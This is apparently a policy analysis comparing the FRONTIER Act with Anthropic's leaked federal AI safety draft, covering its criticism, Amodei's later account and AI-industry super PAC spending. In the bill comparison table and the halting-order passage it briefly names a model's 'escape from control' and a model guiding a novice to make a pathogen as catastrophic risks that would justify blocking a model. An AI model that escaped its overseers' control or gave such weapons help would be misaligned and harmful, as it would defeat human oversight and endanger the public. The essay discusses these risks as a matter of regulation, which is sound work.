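The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish and follow a catastrophic-risk framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also need continuing assessment by an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

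A developer that went 100 days without publishing the required framework could owe up to $100 million under the FRONTIER Act, while California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Overriding state law this way would therefore increase what some developers could owe.

The Act also lets the Commerce secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, if an evaluator discovers that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the evaluator has 72 hours to tell the secretary. The secretary can issue a provisional order at once if there is no time to hear from the developer first. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to decide.

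The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. A final order can replace it for up to 90 days, so the secretary could stop the model for 135 days before having to make a new finding. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), courts generally cannot review the order until it is final. They can then set it aside if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If Anthropic had to stop all sales for the first 45 days, it would lose about $860 million at its late-2025 revenue.

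The Act gives licensed evaluators very broad immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Unlike the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, this immunity would still let victims sue the developer, but they could not sue an evaluator that had carelessly approved a dangerous model. The immunity may persuade more experts to evaluate models, but it also removes one reason to do so carefully.

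Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI had proposed something similar in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, with no action since the day its sponsors introduced it.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic called for binding federal rules in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state AI rules to stand unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic then turned its proposal into a draft bill and shared it with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October.

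| Subject | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| Size of risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of risk | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight; escape from control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from control |
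| Role of the courts | Review a final order afterwards | Decide every question before any order, without deferring to Commerce or evaluators |
| Evaluators | Need a federal licence and must show independence from the industry | Register with Commerce but certify themselves |
| Stricter standards later | Commerce can set and update minimum requirements | Congress would have to pass a new law |
| State laws that survive | General laws, rules on the use of AI, and laws protecting minors | Child-safety, civil-rights and whistleblower laws, and common-law liability |

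Both bills would override state laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and leave child-safety laws in force. This is the opposite of what the selective-responsibility charge implies, since a company that accepted responsibility only for future catastrophes would try to override laws on discrimination and children and leave the catastrophic-risk laws alone.

There are less flattering explanations for Anthropic's choice. After the moratorium's defeat, a bill that overrode child-safety laws would have been hard to pass. Those laws also cost Anthropic relatively little, because it does not allow minors to use its products. Anthropic's decision to keep civil-rights law and common-law liability is more significant, since both can be expensive for a developer. In Illinois in April, Anthropic opposed immunity for catastrophes, and its own draft did not include it.

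The draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft would override state laws on outside evaluation, the central requirement of the Massachusetts proposal. The draft would have let evaluators across the country certify themselves, whereas Massachusetts would have had its attorney general set standards for them.

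### The criticisms and Anthropic's replies

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder to stop a dangerous model. He credited it with better provisions on company security and the risks of automating AI research. But he thought it served Anthropic's business interests, and collected objections from several policy specialists.

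Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". This is a serious problem because the developer would choose and pay the auditor. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their evaluators, but an evaluator that approved dangerous models could lose its licence.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, objected that the draft told judges to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. Nat Purser of AVERI, another of Hashim's sources, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that could change over time.

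Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response. Cimino said that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Anthropic would revise its language to protect the states' role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended court approval, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and the government could abuse it. But he agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

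The fear of abuse is reasonable. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch", and Mowshowitz says the government already blocks models first and argues later, citing its treatment of Claude Fable 5. Involving a judge would protect a company from a politically motivated order, and the judge could still consider both sides' harms. Congress could let a court halt a model for a few days on limited evidence and hold a full hearing afterwards. Mowshowitz notes that federal workplace-safety law, which Cimino uses as a comparison, allows a temporary order without notice to the employer.

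Cimino also correctly pointed out that the draft took its risk thresholds from California law. But California's is a disclosure law, in which a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries mainly limits what a company must study and report. In Anthropic's draft, the threshold would also limit when the government could act. If a model were likely to help someone kill 40 people, and no other injuries or damage were foreseeable, Commerce could not use the draft's blocking power. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness.

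### Amodei's account of the draft

In a post published on 7 December 2026, which also defended Anthropic's record on SB 1047, Amodei says, as translated by 凤凰网, that congressional offices had asked for a formal version of Anthropic's framework and that he told his team to go ahead. He says he did not regard the result as a complete bill or an opening position in negotiations. He admits two mistakes: the text was packaged so that it looked complete, and its preemption clause was too broad. He takes responsibility for both but says he had not read the draft.

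Anthropic had described the draft more confidently in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the draft represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic liked the policies but wrote them up carelessly. But a congressional office that receives bill text from a developer will reasonably assume that the developer would accept it as law. Mowshowitz argues that offering weak terms suggests a company would accept them, even if it would prefer stronger ones.

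Amodei's admission is useful evidence because he concedes the critics' main point about preemption. But he made it seven weeks after the leak, so it does not show what Anthropic would have done if the draft had stayed private. He now says that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that Anthropic will support mandatory testing, access for evaluators similar to an employee's, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build more capable AI. If Anthropic means this, it should ask the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to let states set stricter rules on catastrophic risk.

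Anthropic's private lobbying matches its public statements more closely on the power to block models. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another bill, which Semafor described in September as the only one with a realistic chance before 2027. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, citing Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving Commerce a continuing power to block models. That objection is consistent with Amodei's preference for court oversight. It is also consistent with a wish to avoid costs, because stopping sales of a leading model could cost more than any audit. However, that wish does not explain why Anthropic asked for more disclosure.

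### Leading the Future and its rivals

The companies and their executives also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched that August as a $100 million network backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

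Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows the committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026. Four people gave $75 million of it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the latest of these donations to Silicon Valley's fight against "a growing patchwork of state rules".

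Leading the Future itself claimed a larger total of $140 million for the election cycle, according to Benzinga. NOTUS (2026) reports that an earlier total of $125 million included affiliated committees and nonprofit groups. One of these groups, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, found that the network spent $37.6 million on 243 separate efforts for or against candidates.

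Anthropic funded the opposing side. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. One of them, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to political funds it set up in 2025 to support technology-friendly candidates in state elections.

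The best-known contest was the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target, and one of its affiliates ran advertisements about his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors. The donors presumably did not object to Palantir, so voters could learn little from the advertisements about why the fund opposed Bores. A super PAC affiliated with Public First supported him.

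Avoiding fines under current state laws cannot explain spending on this scale. The rewritten RAISE Act has a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, so $140 million would cover 140 such fines. The donors were more likely trying to influence future laws by electing sympathetic legislators and warning others against sponsoring a bill like Bores's. A coalition led by the Tech Oversight Project asked five House Democrats endorsed by Leading the Future to disavow the group, which it called a mouthpiece for the AI industry.

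### Whether the money matched the words

Brockman donated his own money, and OpenAI is not responsible for everything he does with it. But as president he is one of the company's most senior people, and OpenAI could say publicly that it disagrees with the fund's campaigns, much as it disagreed with TechNet over audits.

Brockman was already a main donor to Leading the Future in 2025, when OpenAI was trying to stop state AI laws, so his donations matched the company's public position at the time. OpenAI then welcomed the rewritten RAISE Act that December and was asking for a stronger SB 53 by August 2026, while Leading the Future campaigned against Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. The company may have changed its mind after Brockman donated, or it may have benefited because its president's donations discouraged the kind of laws it had begun to praise. A public request from OpenAI that the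 group leave the sponsors of such laws alone would support the first explanation.

Meta's spending is easier to reconcile with its public record, since it had openly opposed state regulation and refused to sign the European code. Anthropic's spending also matched its stated policy of supporting AI safety laws. Amodei says in his December post that the company spent considerable resources fighting several attempts at federal preemption. But Anthropic's own draft would have overridden some of the laws it was defending. Anthropic can answer that it opposed only preemption without a strong federal standard, but Amodei himself says the draft's preemption clause went too far.

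The campaign against Bores also fits cost avoidance better than the other critical reading, that donors want to escape responsibility only for present harms. Bores sponsored a catastrophic-risk law, the RAISE Act, so he would have been an odd first target for donors with that aim. However, a donor could honestly think that the original RAISE Act was a bad law.
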